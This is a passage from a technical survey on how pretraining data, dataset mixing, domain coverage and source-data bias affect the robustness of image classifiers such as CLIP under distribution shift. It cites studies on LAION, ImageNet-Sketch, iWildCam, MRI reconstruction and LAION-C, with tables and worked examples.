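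For training set size, they relied on earlier work by Taori's and Miller's groups, which found that using less data leaves a model on the same line. That evidence only covers training sets up to ImageNet's 1.3 million images, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million. Ramanujan and colleagues later tested some of the sizes in between by training CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection. The zero-shot models stayed on roughly the same line at all three sizes, for both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

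To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained a CLIP model on the image-text pairs and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the labels. The classifier was much more accurate, so they also trained classifiers on subsets of the data to compare the two methods at similar ImageNet accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

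| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP on captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP on "a photo of a (class)", all images | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

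The caption-trained model falls between the 30% and 40% classifiers in ImageNet accuracy, so if captions added no robustness, it should also fall between them on the shifted test sets. It does on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but it is slightly worse than both classifiers on sketches and slightly better than both on ObjectNet. A CLIP model trained on a template containing only the class name, instead of captions, was more accurate than the full classifier on ImageNet but less accurate on all four shifted sets.

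Half a million captions may be too few to teach a model much language, so the team also started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP model, which had learned from 400 million captions. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

The next test used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English text. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues started with a vision transformer pretrained on the YFCC images alone with SimCLR, which trains a network to recognize two altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pairs. The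 fine-tuned model's effective robustness was close to CLIP's. It had no text encoder, although its fine-tuning labels came from matching words in the captions.

The team also tried over a hundred variations of the test-time prompts, and none explained the robustness. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model with random guessing had the same effect, because a random classifier loses no accuracy under a shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with three contrastive or related methods, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had somewhat more, though far less than CLIP, and the team did not explain why.

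The remaining explanation is the training distribution, and there is direct evidence for it: models trained on YFCC are consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a text encoder. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of web images, but they did not measure diversity, and two datasets can differ in many other ways. Their experiments show that the choice of training images affects robustness, but not what makes one dataset better than another.

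### Comparing and mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (web images with their alt-text), RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock and a Wikipedia set. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each and tested them zero-shot. All six sources gave the same line on ImageNet-V2, but the best source varied across the other test sets. Shutterstock was best on sketches, RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R.

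*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's CLIP paper, reports that models pretrained on YFCC and on OpenAI's own collection performed about equally well on average but sometimes differed by more than 10% on individual fine-grained datasets. YFCC was better for birds and flowers, which photographers like to shoot, and OpenAI's collection was better for cars and pets. OpenAI guessed that these differences came from the density of relevant images in each dataset.

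When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy fell between the lines for the two sources, so pooling them did not combine their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, also gave the mixture's line, so a team can estimate the effect of adding a source without retraining on the combined data.

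They explain the pattern with a model of two classes and a linear classifier. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data and $\theta_i$ the direction that separates them in test set $i$. Let $\rho$ and $\rho_i$ be the signal-to-noise ratios of the training and test data, $n$ the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, and $\xi$ the noise added by the training algorithm. For large $n$ and $d$,

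$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_i) = \cos(\theta_i, \theta)\,\frac{\rho_i\,\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}.$$

The slope of the line is the value for the OOD test set divided by the value for the ID test set. $n$ and $\xi$ cancel, so the slope depends only on the test sets and the direction $\theta$. More data from the same source moves a model along its line without changing the line. Pooling two sources averages their directions, so the new slope lies between the old ones.

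By the same formula, a mixture of two sources can have higher OOD accuracy than the better source alone, even though its slope is lower. Suppose two sources are equally large and equally noisy. Training on A gives probit scores of 1.0 in-domain and 0.9 out-of-domain (84% and 82% accuracy), while B gives 1.0 and 0.6 (84% and 73%). Replacing half of A with data from B averages the scores, and OOD accuracy falls to 77%. Adding all of B to all of A also doubles $n$, which multiplies the averaged scores by $\sqrt{2}$, giving 1.41 and 1.06 (92% and 86%). The slope drops from 0.9 to 0.75, but OOD accuracy is four points higher than with A alone. In this model, adding an equal amount of B lowers OOD accuracy only if B's OOD score is below about 41% of A's. "Quality, not quantity" is therefore sound advice for someone who can train on only a fixed number of images, but weaker advice for someone who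 can use all the data.

The same analysis supports filtering when an existing model is more robust than one trained on the raw data. Keeping only the examples that agree with the existing model then raises the slope toward that model's. LAION's creators did something similar when they discarded pairs whose image and text had a CLIP similarity below 0.3. The theorem requires CLIP to be more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown this.

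Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million images they had collected of 100 ImageNet classes. On those classes, it was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. The comparison favors the small dataset because most of CLIP's images probably have nothing to do with those 100 classes, but most would probably also be irrelevant to a practitioner's narrow task.

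### Varying the pretraining set for a camera-trap task

Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained several kinds of convolutional network on labeled images, fine-tuned them on iWildCam's 129,809 camera-trap photographs, and compared their scores on the training cameras with their scores on new ones. They chose iWildCam because Miller's group had found that, among models with the same accuracy on its training cameras, those pretrained on ImageNet were distinctly more accurate on new cameras. The experiments changed one property of the pretraining data at a time. iNaturalist, the second main source of pretraining data, contains photographs of plants and animals with expert labels.

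| Property | Comparison | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 150,000 down to 25,000 | lower with fewer images, still well above no pretraining |
| Number of images | 5,000 | about the same as no pretraining |
| Detail of labels | 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232, 17 or 5 | slightly lower at 232, clearly lower at 17, above no pretraining even at 5 |
| Subject | 600 object classes or 400 animal classes | about the same |
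| Classes or images per class | four times more of either, same total | the same |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each | about the same |
| Source | ImageNet or iNaturalist | about the same |
| Source | images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator | the same at 150,000, slightly lower at 1.2 million |
| Source | computer-generated fractals | much lower, above no pretraining |

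The row on subject matter is the most surprising. Pretraining on objects gave as much effective robustness as pretraining on animals, even though the task is only to recognize animals. Scores were slightly lower overall with object pretraining. Some of the object pictures also contained animals, but a check of expert labels found both kinds of label on only 1.1% of images. The amount of data mattered more than any of the other properties, as long as the images looked like photographs.

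### How far the two findings agree

Part of the conflict comes from the range of sizes tested. Ramanujan and colleagues found an effect of quantity between 5,000 and about a million images. They also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million and 400 million pairs, which fell on the same iWildCam line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. Effective robustness on this task seems to stop growing at about the size of ImageNet, although the CLIP models also had a different training objective. The zero-shot test with 10 to 100 million LAION pairs showed no effect of size either. In both studies, more of the same data does not raise the line at the scale of modern pretraining sets.

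Fine-tuning may explain why the amount of pretraining data matters when there is little of it. A zero-shot model learns from one distribution, which stays the same as more examples are added, whereas a fine-tuned model learns from two. With 5,000 pretraining images and 130,000 camera-trap images, the camera-trap distribution dominates, and the model behaves as if it had no pretraining. With a million pretraining images, the pretraining distribution has much more influence. This would resemble the smooth movement between lines that Nguyen and colleagues saw when they changed the proportions of a mixture. The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning presents the two sets one after the other, and neither team tested it.

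The target domains also differ in what a network must learn. Drawings in the pretraining data should help a great deal with recognizing sketches, and experiments that remove such images test this directly. Classifying camera-trap photos mainly requires tolerance of odd angles, poor light and clutter, which a network can probably learn from almost any large set of photographs. This would explain why YFCC, LAION, ImageNet and iNaturalist are interchangeable for iWildCam but not for ImageNet-Sketch.

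iWildCam may also be unusual. Ramanujan and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of DomainNet domains, and for most pairs ImageNet pretraining did not raise the line at all. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. There, subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 ImageNet images all gave about the same modest gain, much smaller than the gain from the full dataset. Merging the labels into 232 classes, which had hardly mattered for camera traps, removed the gain entirely. The ranking of quantity, labels and source thus depends on the shift, and a finding from one target domain is a poor guide to another.

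### Diverse training data for MRI

Lin and Heckel (2024) tested training data diversity in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*. Accelerated MRI shortens a scan by taking only some of the measurements, here a quarter, and a network reconstructs the full image from them. Reconstructions are scored by their similarity to the true image. The networks are trained from scratch, so the results are evidence about training data in general rather than pretraining specifically.

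In one experiment, Lin and Heckel trained models on knee scans from six combinations of scanner and image contrast and tested them on brain scans. Training on all six combinations gave higher effective robustness than training on the single combination that worked best on brains. The same happened when the shift was to a new contrast or a stronger magnet. The larger size of the pooled set is unlikely to explain the gain, because they plotted models trained on different amounts of data against the line.

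A larger test compared models trained on a pool of 13 datasets, with 413,000 image slices in total, with models trained only on fastMRI, the largest single dataset. The pooled models were better on four other datasets and just as good on fastMRI. On one of the four, a set of side-view brain scans, the best network came close to one trained on the target data. However, the pool already contained front and top views from the same collection, so the target was closer to the training data than it sounds. In many of the other tests, networks trained on the target data still did better.

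These results appear to contradict the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found, where a mixture was never better than its best source. Lin and Heckel suggest that a broader pool helps because it contains closer matches to the target images. In their experiments, the average CLIP similarity between each test image and its nearest training image correlated strongly with reconstruction quality. (In Teterwak's study of fine-tuned CLIP models, a similar measure predicted accuracy only weakly.) Mixing may also hurt reconstruction less than it hurts classification. A single network trained on both knee and brain scans did as well on each as a separate network for each, even when one kind of scan was ten times rarer.

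### Whether the benefit survives fine-tuning

A larger pretraining set is less clearly an advantage after fine-tuning. *The Role of Pre-Training Data in Transfer Learning* (Entezari, 2023) compared seven pretraining sets on nine tasks and found that the choice of set matters a great deal when there are few labeled examples, and less as their number grows. Pretraining on LAION took 2,000 times more data to match supervised pretraining on ImageNet. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports that accuracy on a camera-trap dataset improved when CLIP pretraining replaced ImageNet pretraining, but results on five other tasks were mixed. Both studies measured accuracy on the new task, which is only weak evidence about effective robustness.

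Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned CLIP models on one of eight ImageNet variants, such as sketches or cartoons, and measured OOD accuracy on the other seven. Before fine-tuning, models of one architecture pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 38.6%, 42.6% and 48.7%. After full fine-tuning they averaged about 31%, 19% and 16%, so the models pretrained on more data became the less accurate ones.

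The result depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. With a different optimizer and a much lower learning rate, the average loss for one model pretrained on 2 billion pairs shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8. The two largest pretraining sets still gave the least robust models of that architecture. Aggressive fine-tuning on small datasets therefore partly caused the reversal, but the extra robustness from a larger pretraining set appears easier to lose.

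### Curation at a fixed size

Work from 2026 mostly holds the amount of data fixed and improves its composition. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes CLIP models trained on subsets of 11.5 million image-text pairs from the web and tested zero-shot on 38 tasks. The best subsets favored typical examples but stayed varied, which fits the older finding that filtering helps. Only some of the tasks involve distribution shift, so the average score cannot separate robustness from general accuracy.

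*20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) compares two versions of a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, one trained on a public collection of 10 million examples and the other on a curated version of that collection. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, removed duplicates, filtered the data, rebalanced the mixture and added synthetic examples. The architecture, training recipe and number of training tokens stayed the same. With curation, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 59.4% on nine benchmarks that the company labels OOD, and from 55.1% to 70.5% on eleven that it labels ID.

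The amount of training was equal, so this supports composition rather than quantity as the explanation. But "OOD" here means only that a benchmark did not guide the curation, and some of the nine OOD benchmarks test the same skills as the eleven that guided it. Without a baseline fitted across many models, we also can't tell whether curation raised effective robustness or just made the model better overall. The most convincing result is a 3.1-point accuracy gain on BLINK, a benchmark that requires comparing several images, even though every training example contained only one.

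## Domains missing from pretraining and biased training data

CLIP classifies sketches far better than a network trained only on ImageNet. One explanation is that its varied pretraining gave it features that work in new domains. Another is that its web training data included many sketches, in which case its score on ImageNet-Sketch is weak evidence of how well it handles domains missing from pretraining.

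Pretraining data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the data contains a test image or a near-copy of it. In domain contamination, it contains other images in the same style, such as a sketch of a cat when the test image is a sketch of a dog. Near-copies are fairly easy to find and delete, but deleting all images in a style is harder because someone has to decide which ones belong to it.

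### Removing near-copies

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP features. By this measure, 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training data, with 35% accuracy on those with no close counterpart and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

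The team then retrained CLIP without the similar images. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without many of its redundant images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that. For example, if a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet image, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. Afterwards, the test set was as far from the remaining LAION images as from ImageNet. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

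| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A model trained only on ImageNet that scores 68.3% on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. CLIP scored 50.2% on sketches, and 44.8% after near-copies of the test images were removed from its training data, so near-copies account for about 5 points of its 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of the data explain most of the rest. They noted that they had not removed the domain itself. A sketch of a dog in the test set leads to the deletion of very similar dog sketches, but sketches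 of other animals stay in the training data.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, much of the same team removed the style as well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) divided images into natural images, which are mostly photographs, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Images that preserve fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, photographs with large drawn elements and images consisting mainly of text were classed as ambiguous.

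One annotator labeled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets. Two others relabeled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote agreed with the first annotator on 93% of them. The team trained several domain classifiers on 13,000 labeled images and kept one for natural images and one for renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it selected from a validation set belonged to its domain. Because these thresholds were so strict, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions.

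Applying the strict thresholds to LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Renditions make up 7.9% of LAION-200M by the strict thresholds and 13.9% by the ordinary ones, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet. The 2023 experiment had left most renditions in place. Its most heavily pruned training set was still at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million images.

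The test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. The annotator judged 101 of 1,000 images from DomainNet's painting domain to be natural and 104 to be ambiguous, and 111 of 1,000 images from its photograph domain were renditions. The team therefore also used the same classifiers to make clean versions of the test sets.

They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size. In two more training sets, renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the clean test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

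| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data. The model trained on LAION-Natural was the best of the four on natural images, so the loss does not indicate a weaker model overall. On most rendition test sets, this model reached about 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on the random sample, and the ratio barely changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that the ratio would also hold for the much larger sets used to train popular CLIP models. That is plausible, but 57 million is only a seventh of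 the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used.

The original test sets understated the loss in accuracy. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on their renditions, four points more than on the clean versions, presumably because some of the "renditions" were photographs.

### Coverage or generalization

These results support the view that pretraining helps mainly by covering the target domain. Fang's group traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution but did not identify which property of that distribution mattered. These results identify one for renditions, which is that the training data contains them.

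Coverage does not explain all of the out-of-domain accuracy. A model trained on photographs learns something about drawings, since its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. The accuracy due to transfer may be a little lower, because the classifier for natural images was only 95% precise on held-out images and some renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural.

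When the team added renditions to a fixed set of natural images, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition test sets. Even so, a small number of renditions improved accuracy on those test sets more than a much larger number of extra natural images did. Renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, with quickly diminishing returns.

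The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent if CLIP needs to be trained on the style but not on the particular object drawn in that style. Removing close matches to the test sketches from the training data lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while removing nearly all renditions lowered it by about 22. The model may combine what it learned from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs to recognize a drawing of a dog. The 2023 study raised this possibility but did not test it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in training size and test sets.

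If this is right, a team that knows its target domain can add some data from that domain to pretraining and lose little accuracy elsewhere. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues are inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images. They give it as between 1:3 and 1:1 in their text but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption, so only 1:1 fits both.

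The rendition result also leaves much of CLIP's robustness unexplained. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist almost entirely of photographs, the models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as those trained on LAION-200M. Web photographs may cover odd viewpoints and cluttered scenes just as web drawings cover sketches, but nobody has yet tested this by removing such photographs from the training data, which would be difficult because "unusual photograph" is a vaguer category than "drawing". Filtering out drawings may also have changed which objects appear in the training data, since drawings and photographs tend to show different things, and the team did not control for this.

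Retraining CLIP for every domain is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet. They trained its image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned web images to preserve its other abilities. A control model given only the ordinary training reached 57.2% accuracy on DomainNet sketches and 67.0% on its clip art, compared with 45.5% and 53.0% for the model trained to forget.

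But after the procedure, the model still recognized other sketches almost as well as before. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%, while its accuracy on DomainNet's photographs fell by more than 7 points. The model seems to have forgotten DomainNet's images specifically and lost some general ability. This kind of unlearning is therefore a poor substitute for filtering the pretraining data.

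### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another approach is to keep the pretraining data unchanged and build test images that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this because an older benchmark, ImageNet-C, is no longer new to modern models. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression artifacts to ImageNet photographs, and the web contains many blurry and compressed pictures.

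LAION-C applies six stranger distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another photograph with a similar average color.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its color channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
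- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The underlying photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and the model has to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, so chance accuracy is about 6%.

To check whether LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, the team measured each dataset's distance from LAION in the feature space of a CLIP model. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C's distortions are rarer on the web, although photo mosaics and glitch art exist there. The team also cites the lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because models can find images hard to classify even when they were trained on similar ones.

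The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, averaged over all distortions and strengths. All the vision models were also trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Main pretraining data | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million images, partly hidden | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 38 million images, partly hidden | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L, OpenAI | 400 million image-text pairs | 88.3 | 57.8 |
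| CLIP ViT-H, LAION | 2 billion image-text pairs | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | larger ImageNet, labeled | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION | 2 billion image-text pairs | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | none beyond ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not disclosed | – | 50.2 |
| Best human observer | – | – | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | – | – | 47.0 |

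GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the paper has no scores for later general-purpose models, so its results can't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

The best models beat the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Large pretrained models also scored far above the ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, so pretraining seems to help even with distortions it probably did not cover. But the models also differ in size and architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Pretraining on billions of web images did not guarantee robustness. The two ViT-B models have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one pretrained on 2 billion pairs scored 11 points lower on LAION-C. It also processes images in coarser patches, which may explain part of the difference.

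The EVA models' lead may come partly from their pretraining task, filling in hidden parts of images, which is good training for pictures covered in shapes and stickers. These two distortions cover more than 60% of the object at the mildest strength and more than 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on whatever background is still visible. Models and people tend to make mistakes on different pictures, so scoring higher than people does not mean that a model recognizes objects the way they do.

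To test whether the distorted pictures retain enough information to classify, the team also fine-tuned the CLIP ViT-H model on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. As with the renditions, the model did much better once its training data covered the domain.

### Biased source data

A model can also fail on familiar kinds of images. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. It may use the setting as a clue and mislabel a cat in a garden, although it has seen both cats and gardens. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps with new kinds of input but does not repair such biases in the source data.

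A shift is out-of-support if the target domain contains inputs that could not reasonably have come from the source domain, such as night photographs when all the training photographs were taken by day. It is in-support if the target domain contains the same kinds of inputs in different proportions, such as a higher share of cats photographed outdoors.

Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights $w$ that gives input $x$ the score $w^\top x$. The source inputs lie in a subspace $W_{ref}$ of the full input space, which means that some directions never vary in the training data. The classes overlap enough for the loss to have a minimum. If gradient descent starts from weights $w_{init}$, with a suitable learning rate, it converges to

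$$\hat{w} = w^*_{ref} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{ref}^{\perp}}\, w_{init}.$$

The first term depends only on the source data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every source input. Training never changes this part, because each gradient step is a weighted sum of the source inputs. Within the subspace spanned by those inputs, the loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point. Pretraining, which supplies $w_{init}$, can therefore affect predictions only on inputs outside that subspace.

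The cats and dogs make a small example, with invented numbers. Describe each photograph by three features:

- $x_1$ is $+1$ if the animal's shape looks like a cat's and $-1$ if it looks like a dog's. It is right for 80% of the animals, indoors and outdoors alike.
- $x_2$ is $+1$ indoors and $-1$ outdoors. In the training data, 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors.
- $x_3$ is 0 by day and 1 at night. All the training photographs were taken by day.

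A positive score means cat. With equally many cats and dogs, the loss is lowest when the weight on shape is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ and the weight on setting is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, so the classifier follows the setting whenever the two clues disagree. It is right 90% of the time on similar photographs, but only 10% of the time if the pattern reverses and 90% of cats are outdoors. A classifier that used only shape would be right 80% of the time in both cases. A better starting point does not help, because training arrives at 1.4 and 2.2 regardless.

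Training never changes the weight on night, because $x_3$ is 0 in every training photograph. If that weight starts at $-4$ by chance, it outweighs the other two clues, whose combined score is at most 3.6, and the classifier labels every animal a dog at night. If pretraining has set the weight to 0, the classifier is as accurate at night as by day.

Deep networks are not linear, and fine-tuning rarely runs to a single minimum, so the argument needs testing on real models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built four shifts from ImageNet, two in-support and two out-of-support. In one in-support shift, half of the training images had a color tint specific to their class, while the test images had random tints. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies between training and test. The out-of-support shifts either added random tints only at test time or turned the test images upside down.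 Pretrained vision transformers, fully fine-tuned on the training images, had substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones. Training the head first, which is meant to protect pretrained features, did not help on the in-support shifts either.

Pretraining helped somewhat in only one case, when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. So few images broke the pattern that the shift resembled an out-of-support one, and a pretrained model may learn more from a few counterexamples.

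The limit applies to models fine-tuned in full until they do well on the source data. A zero-shot model hasn't been trained on the source data, so it can't have picked up that data's biases. Models fine-tuned with a very low learning rate or very little training also kept some of that robustness, but they were generally less accurate on both the source and target data.

The evidence on natural shifts is more mixed. One study compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some pretrained models had high effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2. Zero-shot CLIP models lose less accuracy than other models on ImageNet-V2, so fine-tuning on ImageNet probably removes that advantage.

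They also split each target set into images that could have come from ImageNet and images that could not, using a classifier trained to tell the target set from ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more on the images unlike ImageNet, even after they adjusted for difficulty. But only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as similar to ImageNet, so the ImageNet-Sketch comparison relies on a small group. On ImageNet-V2, the classifier marked 8,080 of 10,000 images as unlike ImageNet, although they look much like ImageNet images to a person, and pretraining barely helped on either part.

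"New" here means new relative to the source data. Sketches are new relative to ImageNet but common in the data that many of these models were pretrained on, so part of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch probably comes from having seen sketches in pretraining. Pretraining can also make a model worse on new inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was not sensitive to them.

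### Combining pretraining with less biased data

If pretraining and bias correction fix different errors, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW's satellite images, where the target domain is later years and models do worst in underrepresented regions. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50, then retrained its head on data that weighted every region equally, a method called deep feature reweighting. Each step gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. As expected, the two steps mostly corrected errors on different images. But the reweighting used labeled images from WILDS's out-of-domain validation set, so some of its benefit may come from training on data outside the original training years.

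The other option is to replace the biased data. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model trained on it to recognize blond hair can use gender as a clue and then do badly on blond men. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair color. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was barely more robust than models trained from scratch.

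They then built a training set of only 64 images: 32 portraits of women and a copy of each with the hair color changed. An image generator recolored the hair, and the team discarded any changes it made elsewhere in the picture. Age, face and hairstyle were therefore the same in both classes, so the model could not use them to tell the classes apart. The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on these 64 images, had high overall accuracy and was more robust than the version fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

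The small set contained no men, yet the pretrained model performed better on men than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data. The models trained from scratch also became more robust, but they needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though less well than editing the pictures.

The team chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of 64 images, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. Someone with only 64 images could not tune the model this way and might get a worse result.

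## Whether a larger model is more robust by itself

"Larger models are more robust" can mean that they have higher OOD accuracy or higher effective robustness. A separate question is whether either gain remains when the data and training method stay the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network has 75% ID accuracy and 55% OOD accuracy, a large one has 85% and 67%, and both fall exactly on the line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The large network's OOD accuracy is 12 points higher, but both networks have zero effective robustness. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 18, so the large network would look more robust in a study that reports only the drop. If the large network also trained on ten times as many images, the comparison cannot show that size caused any of the gain.

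Comparisons across published models usually have this last problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a curve relating the size of image models to their failure rates on altered pictures, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The failure rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for the smallest models to under 15% for the largest version of DINOv2. Models of similar size had similar scores even when their training objectives differed, which the paper cites as evidence that capacity matters more than the training method. But the models learned from different data, and the curve does not separate the effect of data from the effect of size. When Kim's group kept the pretraining data fixed, greater depth helped plain vision transformers but made little difference to most other networks.

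### Larger networks on the same data

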